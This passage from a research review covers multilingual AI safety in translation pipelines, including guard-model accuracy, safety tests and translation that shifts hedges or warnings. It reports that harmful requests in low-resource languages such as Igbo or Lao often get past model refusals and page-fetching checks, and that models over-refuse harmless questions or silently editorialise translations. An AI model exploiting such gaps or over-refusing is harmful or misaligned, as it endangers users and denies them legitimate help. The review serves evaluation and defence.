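In nearly every combination of model and language, harmful content moved the model's state less than 10% as far in the refusal direction as harmful content in English did. For literal Hausa translations in Qwen2.5, the figure was 0.97%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

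Native speakers also rewrote the literal translations as people in their communities might say them. In Hausa and Twi, this wording produced a weaker signal than the literal translation in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. A benchmark of literal translations may therefore overstate how well a check on the original question works. But the experiment measured the models' internal states rather than their replies, and a weak signal could simply mean that the model is poor at Hausa.

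Multilingual guard models have similar trouble. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard on 17 languages, none of them a low-resource African language, and compared it with existing guards by F1 score. This score combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On one benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 60.8 in English and 25.7 in the other languages, while the best version of PolyGuard fell from 72.1 to 35.3. On another benchmark, Llama Guard 3 fell only from 79.9 to 78.1, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the test.

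Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages for both kinds of mistake. Their harmless examples resembled hate speech, such as someone quoting abuse in order to condemn it. Their harmful examples were hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The table shows results for the two largest guard models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
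|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard caught more hate speech because it flagged more text of every kind. The 8B Qwen guard was much better than a small Qwen guard at telling hateful from harmless text in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Roman letters. Romanized text matters for real services because some of the eye hospital patients whose questions make up HEALTH-PARIKSHA wrote Indian languages this way. Developers designed these guards to screen requests to chatbots, so testing them on hate speech went beyond their intended use. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems.

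### A test of requests, pages and answers

A model with search can refuse a request before it fetches a document or after it reads one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) measured the two decisions separately. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a web page that directly assisted the harmful goal. An English instruction told the model to judge whether a request was appropriate and safe before fetching the page. They changed the language of the request, the page and the answer one at a time, and used saved copies of the pages to keep the content the same.

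On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. In the table, "lower-resource" means Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The last three columns give the share of answers that were harmful after the model fetched the page.

| Models | Fetched: English | Fetched: Chinese, Hindi | Fetched: lower-resource | Harmful: English | Harmful: Chinese, Hindi | Harmful: lower-resource |
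|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (3–14B) | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two larger open models (27–31B) | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

The difference between languages varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched 21.3% of the pages in English and 77.4% in Igbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched 39.5% in English and all of them in Lao and Haitian Creole. Claude Sonnet 4 fetched slightly fewer in Chinese and Hindi than in English. All the closed models date from 2025.

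The same rise could occur if the models fetched more pages of every kind in Igbo, so the researchers ran a control with harmless requests to summarise a page. The four closed models fetched about 95% of the pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the share rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 points to 22.0, so the models were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

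Bad translations don't explain much of the effect either. For the Igbo requests that automated judges rated as faithful translations, the average rise across the ten models was still 23.3 points, compared with 27.5 for the full set. The pattern also held when the request contained no web address and the closed models had to decide whether to look something up. They did so for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages. Translating the safety instruction and the search tool's description into the user's language made the problem worse by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

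The language of the answer affected how often models gave harmful answers, but the language of the page had no consistent effect. When closed models had to answer an English request in the language of the page instead of in English, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where the share rose by 12.3 points. The average change in Igbo and Swahili was too small to distinguish from zero. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model answered in English.

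The small models often failed to understand requests in the lower-resource languages, so the drop in their share of harmful answers there, from 64.3% to 52.7%, may not mean they are safer. In a separate test, they could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages, depending on the language.

An automated audit then sorted the answers that had not counted as harmful into real refusals and language failures, meaning answers that were unusable or in which the model declined because of the language. When the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of the audited answers were real refusals and 51.5% were language failures. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were real refusals and 79.2% were language failures. Some of these failures were vague, generic answers that may have been indirect refusals. Without them, the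 share of language failures in Igbo and Swahili drops to 62.5%. For the larger open models and the closed ones, real refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of the audited answers in each language.

No native speaker checked the translated requests. GPT-4o labeled which answers in the audit were harmful, and no person checked those labels, although GPT-4o agreed reasonably well with human annotators in English, Chinese and Hindi.

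The experiment applies only indirectly to a pivot-translation pipeline, because these models read the request in its original language, while a model in a pipeline receives English. If translation into English preserves the harmful content, the English column probably predicts the model's behavior better than the other columns do, and answering in English may also avoid the extra harm seen when models answered in Chinese or Hindi. The results for other languages apply more directly to a pipeline that also passes the original question to the model, as the ASHABot team tried.

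### Checks that read the English question

Checking the English question avoids the checker's weakness in Hausa or Somali but makes the check depend on the translator. The guard built in *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) identifies the language of a text, translates the text into English and then labels it as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy was 97.20% on 500 AI-written answers in English but 70.38% on translations of those answers into 132 languages.

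They traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translator originally covered about 50 languages, and they used limited data to train it on the others. Its average BLEU score was then about 40 for the original languages and 19 for the new ones.

Whether translating first helped also varied among larger languages. In Hindi, X-Guard was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, which reads Hindi directly. In French, X-Guard was right 70.4% of the time and Llama Guard 87.2%. French is one of the easier languages for most translators, so X-Guard's own translator is probably the problem. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe X-Guard as a proof of concept.

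Translation did better in *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), which compared systems by how reliably they scored toxic comments above harmless ones. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of a translator and an English classifier beat the best off-the-shelf classifier reading the original text. Translation had an advantage because there were more combinations to choose from, but it still won in 12 languages when both sides used the same classifier. It won in only three of seven languages when the competing classifier had been trained on comments from the same source as the test.

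Low-resource users stand to gain less from translating first, because the benefit grew with the amount of text available in a language and with the quality of the translation. Detecting toxic comments also differs from detecting harmful requests. An insult is toxic but doesn't request anything, and a request for help with fraud can be polite.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver asked whether translation can make a harmful request look harmless. They translated 1,213 safety test prompts from English into 11 languages and had Gemma 3 (12B) label every version separately. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign after translation. The figure ranged from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

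Much of that 6.7% probably comes from the judge's own inconsistency. Gemma's labels were correct for only 88.7% of the English prompts, and its accuracy on the translations was at most 3.5 points lower. Gemma was also given each translation next to its source, across a wider collection that also included conversations and mathematics problems. It rated 99.6% of these translations as preserving the intent or the mathematics. That figure may be too high, since language models tend to overrate translations.

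Human labels suggest that clear translations usually preserve harmfulness. Kumar and colleagues asked annotators to label English texts and their translations into 16 languages as safe or harmful. The majority labels for the source and the translation had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed much less with one another about which texts were harmful, with an alpha of 0.46.

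Both experiments translated from English into fairly large languages. A pipeline instead translates the user's message into English, often from a language that its translator handles much less well, and the message may be misspelled or wrongly transcribed.

### Translators that refuse or soften the text

A general language model may treat the text it is given to translate as a request and refuse it, whereas a dedicated translation model translates whatever it receives, however badly. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes declined to translate the toxic comments they wanted to classify. The refusal rate was by far the highest for Thai. It was well under 1% for several languages with less digital text, including Amharic, Telugu and Kannada, possibly because the model was less likely to detect that the comments were toxic.

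Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. In five languages, annotators checked a sample of texts that Llama had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. But the extra training made toxicity detection worse in some of the lower-resource languages.

Al Sahili and colleagues had similar trouble preparing their safety prompts. In a pilot with 70 Thai translations, GPT-4o produced five invalid outputs under one set of instructions, and some of them looked like refusals. They instead chose GPT-5-mini, which produced no detectable refusals in the pilot. The Gemma model they used as a judge rated only 0.3% of the finished safety and conversation translations as softer than the original.

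News translation has produced more worrying examples. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes several in its undated account *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. Its staff saw language models refuse to translate mainstream articles because the story conflicted with the model company's values. Models also rewrote hostile statements in a neutral tone and inserted their own comments without marking them as additions. In one illustration, a model adds a sentence calling a Russian government claim about Ukraine false. The account gives no counts, so it is evidence that these things happen but not of how often.

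An inbound translator might return "I can't help with that" instead of the user's question in English, and the software would then search for documents using that refusal as the query. An outbound translator could refuse to translate an accurate English answer about a drug overdose or a sexually transmitted infection, even though every safety check had approved it. A developer who looks only at the English logs would see a good answer and no refusal.

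Softening during translation into English is harder to notice. If a woman describes her husband's threats and the translation describes an argument, the assistant may give advice about communication instead of safety. There is no harmful request for a guard to detect, and the English question looks complete.

### Checks on the answer

An answer can be unsafe even if the question was harmless. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (undated) tested guards on answers to questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. It combined Roya Pakzad's work on multilingual safety with software by Daniel Nissani. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered the same 30 questions in English and in Farsi. Three guards scored every answer against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. A Farsi speaker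 with experience of refugee issues also scored the answers.

Changing only the language of the policy moved the Glider guard's score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or fail, changed its result for 10% to 21% of answers. FlowJudge's scores almost never moved by two points, but they tended to be higher than the human's, especially for Farsi answers. For Mistral Small, they were 1.18 points higher on Farsi answers and 0.43 points higher on English ones.

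The guards' explanations for their scores also contained made-up claims, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. One Glider explanation cited the misuse of names that didn't appear in the answer. One from FlowJudge said an answer discouraged medical help, which it hadn't done. GPT-5-nano rejected an answer about whether Croatian authorities could make an asylum seeker unlock a phone, on the grounds that it helped people evade the law. One person scored all the answers, and Glider and FlowJudge were run only once, so some of the variation may be random.

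Dangerous advice can also pass a general safety policy. Telling someone to contact their country's embassy is usually harmless, but it may expose a political asylum seeker to persecution. The guards could not look up facts, yet they confidently approved answers that gave different deadlines for the same asylum appeal. The Mozilla.ai policy also counted missing disclaimers on medical, legal and mental health topics as a safety failure.

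If outbound translation changes the answer, a check on the English version will miss the change. A check on the translated answer has the same weakness in the user's language as a check on the original question. In the institutes' test, Vij and colleagues found that an automated judge's labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi.

The automated judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Models wrote such replies in English as well as in Swahili, Telugu and several other languages. A guard at the end of a pipeline could easily make the same mistake.

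Refusals may also be harder to recognise in some languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. In Cantonese, some steered the user towards a legal alternative. Software that counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot help" would miss these indirect refusals. An English refusal may sound blunt and rude to the user after outbound translation.

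### Harmless questions that get refused

Suppose a health service receives 1,000 questions, ten of them harmful. If its guard catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it blocks about 50 harmless questions along with the nine harmful ones. For most services, then, a guard's mistakes mainly affect people with ordinary questions.

Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions in English, and between 13.0% (Chinese) and 23.7% (Bengali) in the 11 other languages they tested. It mostly refused unsafe prompts about as often as in English, so the extra refusals added little safety. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in the same set in English, but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. A developer who switches from Qwen to Llama to reduce unnecessary refusals could therefore end up with a model that answers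 more unsafe prompts in these languages.

Dahir found the same kind of variation in Somali after giving each of the four models 50 ordinary, harmless requests as a control. Aya refused 34% of them, Qwen 12%, Gemma 4% and Llama none. But Llama gave a helpful reply to only 2%, so its lack of refusals didn't help users.

A cautious model can also withhold help without refusing. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four larger open models with versions of the same models that no longer had their refusal behaviour. The test used harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each language $L$, the cost of safety training was the probability that GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, found the altered version's answer more helpful:

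$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{altered model's answer preferred} \mid L)$$

Comparing each model with another version of itself mostly controls for its being generally weaker in Thai than in English. The loss was usually larger outside English. Qwen3-32B was a partial exception because its loss was small in some languages, but this came with weaker protection against harmful requests.

Refusals explained most of the drop in helpfulness on the questions closest to being harmful, but little of it on the other two sets. There, the model usually answered, but gave fewer practical steps and covered less of the topic. A patient who gets a vague reply about a medicine may not realise that the model could have said more.

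All of these models read the question in its original language. A pipeline with a good English translation should spare its users most of the extra refusals, because the model treats their questions like any others written in English. A poor translation can introduce alarming words that the user never wrote, as in the example of the neighbour's cattle. These experiments don't measure how often that leads to a refusal.

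Whether a request is harmless can also depend on where the user lives. Canadian annotators who judged the Cantonese replies for Vij and colleagues found that some prompts meant to test copyright violations were not violations in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. Even a perfect English translation of a question about copying the poem wouldn't show which country's law a guard should apply.

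## How hedges, caveats and referrals change on the way back

An answer that passes every safety check still has to go through outbound translation. In the armyworm example, the translator might turn "probably" into "certainly", or choose an accurate Chichewa word that the farmer hears as politeness rather than doubt. Even a perfect translation is little use if the model left out the rule against spraying just before harvest, or referred the farmer to an extension officer in a district that has none.

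### Hedges that change strength in translation

Chechelnitsky, Lakshmy and colleagues (2025), in *CONFI-Lingual*, tested whether GPT-4o preserves expressions of confidence when it translates. Each test sentence was in English and paired a confidence phrase with a short piece of trivia, along the lines of "I'm 100% certain that bananas are in fact berries". GPT-4o translated each sentence into another language and back into English. The test covered 17 languages, with 210 round trips per language and 3,570 in total.

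The team needed a number for how confident a sentence sounds, so they built a scorer:

1. They started from an earlier experiment, which had measured the percentage of people willing to accept a language model's answer when it came with a particular phrase.
2. They converted sentences containing those phrases into vectors and trained a regression model to predict the percentage from the vector.
3. They tested the scorer on phrases that were not in its training data. Its predictions correlated closely with the measured percentages (0.91).

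They then scored the confidence of every sentence before and after its round trip. They counted a change only if the two scores differed by more than 0.0321, one standard deviation of all the differences. By this measure, 74.6% kept their confidence, 15.2% came back more confident and 10.2% came back less confident. These directions follow the paper's wording, but its printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make a rise in confidence negative.

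The 74.6% is less reassuring than it looks, because about 68% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average, however spread out the values are. If GPT-4o had distorted every hedge twice as badly, the standard deviation would also have doubled, and the share of "unchanged" sentences would have stayed the same. The direction of change among the remaining sentences is more informative, with about three rises in confidence for every two falls.

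The scorer also can't capture some changes in meaning with a single confidence score. In one example, "I'm pretty certain it's" came back from Kannada as "it may be surprising that", and the scorer recorded a significant fall in confidence. But many readers would find the second version more confident, because saying that it may be surprising that honey never spoils takes it for granted that honey never spoils. The translation had replaced a comment on the speaker's certainty with a comment on the listener's surprise.

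The shift towards greater confidence was about as common in languages with a lot of digital text as in those with little. It was statistically significant in three of the five high-resource languages, three of the six medium-resource ones and four of the six low-resource ones. Being related to English seems to have mattered more. The shift appeared in seven of the eight languages from the same family as English, including Russian, Marathi and Scottish Gaelic, but in only three of the nine others (Arabic, Finnish and Kannada). The paper concludes that increases in confidence are more likely in languages less similar to English, which seems to conflict with its own results. Seventeen languages are too few to settle the question, and none of them comes from sub-Saharan Africa.

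An ordinary quality check would probably miss these shifts. For six of the languages, Chechelnitsky and colleagues compared the change in confidence with the COMET-Kiwi score of the translation out of English. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 and none was statistically significant, so a translation that scored well was about as likely to have changed the hedge as one that scored poorly.

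These results may not apply directly to a pivot-translation pipeline. The experiment used one general language model and no dedicated translator such as IndicTrans. Its sentences were short, while a real answer may contain several hedges that depend on one another. Each sentence was also translated twice, whereas an answer goes through only outbound translation. GPT-4o could have made a hedge too strong in Kannada and then restored its original strength when translating back, or introduced the mistake only when translating back, so the rate for outbound translation alone could be higher or lower.

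One possible cause of the shifts is that machine translators reuse the most common equivalents. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) compared Google Translate with human translators on Russian presidential press conferences and three classic Russian novels. In the novels, Google Translate used significantly fewer different words to express certainty and opinion than the human translators did, and repeated each one more often. Standard text-similarity measures did not detect this. If translation out of English behaves the same way, "quite possibly", "probably" and "very likely" could all become one word. However, the study was small and looked only at translation into English.

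The ambiguity of the English word "may" is another possible cause. "You may feel dizzy" expresses a possibility, while "you may stop the tablets" gives permission, and some languages use different words for the two. A translation of "The infection may return, so you may need more tablets" is safe only if it expresses both uses of "may" as possibilities.

### Warnings that lose urgency

A warning can lose strength in the same way as a hedge. Ticona and Anastasopoulos's *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) used a small version of the translation model NLLB-200 to translate 100 invented disaster scenarios from English into 29 languages. Native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi then rated the urgency of scenarios on a six-level scale, reading half in English and half in their own language.

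Most ratings matched or differed by one level. For example, 66.7% of the scenarios rated "Very Low" in English were rated "Low" in translation. But a few fell from "Critical" to "Not Urgent", and the researchers suspect that the translation of words such as "immediately" is responsible. Two people per language shared the work, and different people rated the English and translated versions of each scenario, so some of the shifts may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

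The language model Llama 3.2 was much less consistent than the human raters. It labelled a gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. A developer who used a model like this to check translated warnings would get false alarms and false reassurance.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also tested four open translation and language models on COVID-19 texts and found that the models translated worse out of English than into it. The table shows the best score any of the four achieved on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words.

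| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 39.0 | 22.5 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 36.3 | 20.8 |
| Hausa | 30.6 | 20.4 |
| Southern Pashto | 33.7 | 19.0 |
| Tigrinya | 32.9 | 16.8 |

As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat a score below 20 as a sign of significant information loss, and a score in the 20s as a sign that the translation conveys the general meaning but has major errors. They advise against using machine translation for critical messages in Tigrinya and Sorani. If these scores are a fair guide, a pipeline may translate a Pashto speaker's question adequately and still garble the reply.

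The size of the gap is uncertain. BLEU scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, because exact matches are harder to achieve in languages that build long words. The set-up may also have been faulty for some languages, since NLLB scored only 5.6 when translating into Latin American Spanish, which should be one of its easiest. The tests date from 2025 and did not include the large commercial models.

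### Hedges that readers take differently

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge, so a translation that keeps every hedge in the English may seem timid or evasive. *To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich, 2011) compared popular science articles in English, their German translations and articles originally written in German. The English articles used words such as "might" and "perhaps" much more often than the German originals, which preferred words for high probability, such as "probably". The translations fell in between. Skilled human translators evidently adapt some hedges to what readers expect, so not every change is a mistake, and changes should be judged by whether they leave the reader with the right amount of doubt.

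Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured this through people's choices. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Each person chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up, 30 times in English and 30 times in the other language.

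Bilingual speakers tested in both languages were more likely to rely on a reply without checking it when its hedge was in Japanese than when it was in English. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Japanese hedges probably convey less doubt because tentative phrases are the norm in Japanese. In a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-4o used a weak phrase such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones.

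The researchers also estimated how often people would accept a confident answer that was wrong:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident wording}) \times P(\text{rely} \mid \text{confident wording})$$

The first probability comes from GPT-4o's answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the second from the experiment with bilingual speakers.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
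|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

A rough estimate of the risk for a Japanese user of a pivot-translation pipeline multiplies the English error rate by the Japanese rate of reliance, which gives 0.113 × 0.789, or about 8.9%. That is higher than the risk for an English reader, even though it assumes that translation changes nothing. It also assumes that Japanese readers treat translated phrases like those GPT-4o writes in Japanese, which the experiment didn't test.

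A translator that drops "probably" turns a hedged answer into a plain one, which may do more harm than replacing the hedge with a stronger phrase. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is Tarawa", even more than on answers that stress certainty.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked what people think a hedge means. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of certainty in seven languages. For 80 answers in each language, native speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to give of its answer being correct. The table shows the average lower and upper estimates across all four levels.

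| Language | Lower limit | Upper limit | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 61% | 10 |
| German | 37% | 61% | 10 |
| French | 37% | 63% | 10 |
| Italian | 47% | 69% | 10 |
| Chinese | 41% | 66% | 8 |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% | 9 |
| Hindi | 39% | 68% | 7 |

A hedge evidently covers a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and in Hindi the average range was 29 points wide. The researchers therefore described each expression with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They chose the curve's two parameters to maximise

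$$\sum_i \log\big[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\big]$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits that rater $i$ gave, and $F(x)$ is the share of the curve's area that lies below $x$. The best curve is the one that puts as much of its area as possible inside the raters' ranges.

Speakers of different languages disagreed most about answers at the two ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the least certain answers than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese speakers saw less confidence in the most certain answers than speakers of any other language did. Judgments of moderately certain answers varied least.

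These differences may come from the model that wrote the answers as well as from the people who rated them. GPT-5 mini wrote separate expressions in each language instead of translating a common set, so its least certain Hindi answers may have been more confident than its least certain English ones. The researchers also excluded raters who gave low probabilities to very confident answers or high probabilities to very doubtful ones. This rule excluded three of the ten Hindi raters. It removes careless raters, but it could also remove people who understand hedges in an unusual way, and the study was about how people understand hedges.

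The Japanese results of the two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Rathi and colleagues measured what people did with the model's answers, and found that Japanese speakers relied on confident answers more often. Terranova and colleagues measured what people thought the model meant, and found that Japanese speakers saw less confidence in such answers. Someone may think that a model sounds only fairly sure and still decide not to look up the capital of Kiribati. For a patient deciding whether to go to a clinic, what people do with an answer is closer to what matters.

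Neither experiment included a very low-resource language. The closest was Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more digital text than Hausa or Chichewa. Rathi and colleagues say they chose high-resource languages because crowdworkers were easiest to find for them. Their participants also had to be fluent in English, unlike many of the people who depend on a pipeline. To learn how Hausa speakers understand the Hausa for "probably", a developer would have to ask them, preferably by playing the answer aloud if the service delivers it that way.

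### Caveats that the model never wrote

Translation can't preserve a caveat that isn't in the English answer, and medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from English answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for disclaimers, meaning explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

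The disclaimer rate for 2022 is somewhat uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from that year. The 2025 rates were clearly low. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and the highest rate for any 2025 model was 2.1%. Disclaimers were also rare where a mistake could be especially dangerous. Across all years, they appeared in 2.5% of answers about medicines and 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment.

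The share of medical answers containing any warning may be higher than 1%, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor or look for specific caveats such as "not during pregnancy". Both could have become more common over the same period. The models also had no special instructions, whereas the developer of a health service can tell the model to include warnings, or can add fixed, human-translated ones.

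*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of health answers in English and Chinese, also found almost no excessive disclaimers in newer models. The researchers wrote 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, and varied the language and style to produce 4,320 prompts. They gave these to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse answers. Average scores were between 1.000 and 1.002 for excessive disclaimers, and just as low for avoiding the question or sending the user elsewhere.

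The two teams disagree about whether this is good. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, while Xu and colleagues count heavy use of disclaimers as a fault. For someone who can't easily reach a doctor, a specific caveat such as "Don't give this to a child under two" is probably more useful than a general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", because the caveat tells a parent what to do.

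The answers in *MIRA* left out specific content. Average scores for omitting or weakening important information, such as risks and next steps, ranged from 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.9 for Llama 3.3. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the problem was omission rather than false information.

When the question was formal and used accurate medical terms, four of the five models (all but Llama) left out less in Chinese than in English. A pipeline that pivots through English therefore doesn't necessarily start with the most complete answer. But Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text, so this result is weak evidence about Hausa or Pashto.

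The wording of the question had a more consistent effect than its language. All five models left out more when an English question used everyday, loosely structured language than when it used medical terms. Across all the models and both languages, the difference was small, about 0.12 points on the five-point scale. If a pipeline translates a user's question into simple or clumsy English, the model might leave more out of its answer than if the translation used terms like "hypertension" and "contraindicated". Xu and colleagues didn't use translated questions, so this is only a plausible risk.

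Instructing the models to keep the medical content the same however the user wrote reduced the omission score by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but slightly increased it for DeepSeek.

### Answers that stay warm but lose substance

Patients may not notice when an answer is incomplete, because it can sound as caring as a complete one. *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with 21 questions from patient forums in English, Hebrew, French, Russian, Arabic and Thai. Two physicians per language rated the 504 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

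The language of the question accounted for 27.5% of the variation in a combined score for clinical substance, while the choice of chatbot accounted for 3.5%. Language accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in empathy. The physicians gave a catastrophic rating in 3.6% of cases in English and 15.5% in Hebrew and Thai, or about 6 and 26 of the 168 ratings per language (84 answers, each rated by two physicians). Empathy scores were no better than chance at identifying the answers with dangerous safety ratings.

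Different physicians rated each language, so stricter raters in Hebrew and Thai could explain part of the gap. Strictness would less easily explain why the gap appears in clinical substance but not in empathy, unless physicians agree less about one than the other.

The answers left out some of the most urgent information. None of the 24 relevant answers explained that stroke treatment depends on acting quickly. None of the 24 answers in one case worked through the possibility of carbon monoxide poisoning, and none of the 24 in another addressed the workplace side of a severe allergic reaction. Four chatbots and six languages make 24 combinations, so these figures appear to include the English answers. If so, a pipeline that wrote its answers in English would have left out the same information, and even a flawless translation would not have restored it.

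By contrast, none of the 120 answers the researchers checked for key facts confidently stated a wrong one. This makes the problem harder to detect, because someone comparing an answer with a medical reference could spot a false claim but would notice an omission only if they knew what the answer should have included. Omissions introduced when health advice is translated have the same effect on the patient.

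### A warning that appeared only in English

The models may also write a warning in English and leave it out in other languages. In 2025, the translators' organisation Respond Crisis Translation and Roya Pakzad's research group Taraaz compared how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the kinds of questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask, in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) reports 655 evaluations based on 120 expert-written prompts. Eight linguists rated each pair of answers for accuracy, practical usefulness, tone and empathy, fairness, safety and privacy, and access to information.

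In one scenario from Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss said they couldn't see a doctor because they were undocumented. These symptoms can be signs of tuberculosis or cancer. The models gave a list of herbal remedies in every non-English run. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to give the list, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised professional care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

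The models answered directly in each language, so outbound translation didn't remove the warning. A pipeline would have sent Gemini an English question and could have received the warning if inbound translation kept the symptoms. Outbound translation would then have had to convey how serious the symptoms were. But Gemini gave the warning in only some of its English answers, so a pipeline would have delivered it only some of the time.

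The English answers were better overall on every aspect that Respond Crisis Translation reports, and the largest gaps in accuracy, tone and empathy were in Kurdish and Pashto. Rebaz, one of the Kurdish linguists, found that some of the Kurdish text was complete nonsense. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports a similar result for Farsi from a smaller test of the same three models. The Farsi speaker's average score out of five was lower for Farsi answers than for English ones with Gemini (4.31 against 4.53), GPT-4o (3.66 against 3.93) and Mistral Small (3.55 against 4.10).

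The factual accuracy ratings call for some caution because, as Taraaz notes, the linguists could use Google to check organisations, contact details and laws but did not always verify them fully. Respond Crisis Translation also has a stake in the conclusion, since it provides human translation and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. The data are public, so others can check the results.

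The linguists' work also exposed a problem with counting warnings automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an AI judge on the same answers, credited several with a safety disclaimer that wasn't there. It flagged gaps in tone and empathy in 159 cases, while the linguists found them in 241. The linguists often marked "unsure" when rating fairness, which the AI judge never did. A developer relying on such a judge could wrongly conclude that the Pashto answers contain the required caveats.

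### Referrals that the user cannot follow

Even Gemini's better English answer advised the person with chest pain to seek professional care, though they had just explained that they couldn't see a doctor. A useful referral would name a clinic that treats undocumented patients, preferably one that doesn't share their details with immigration officials. A perfect Pashto translation of "see a doctor" would still lack that information.

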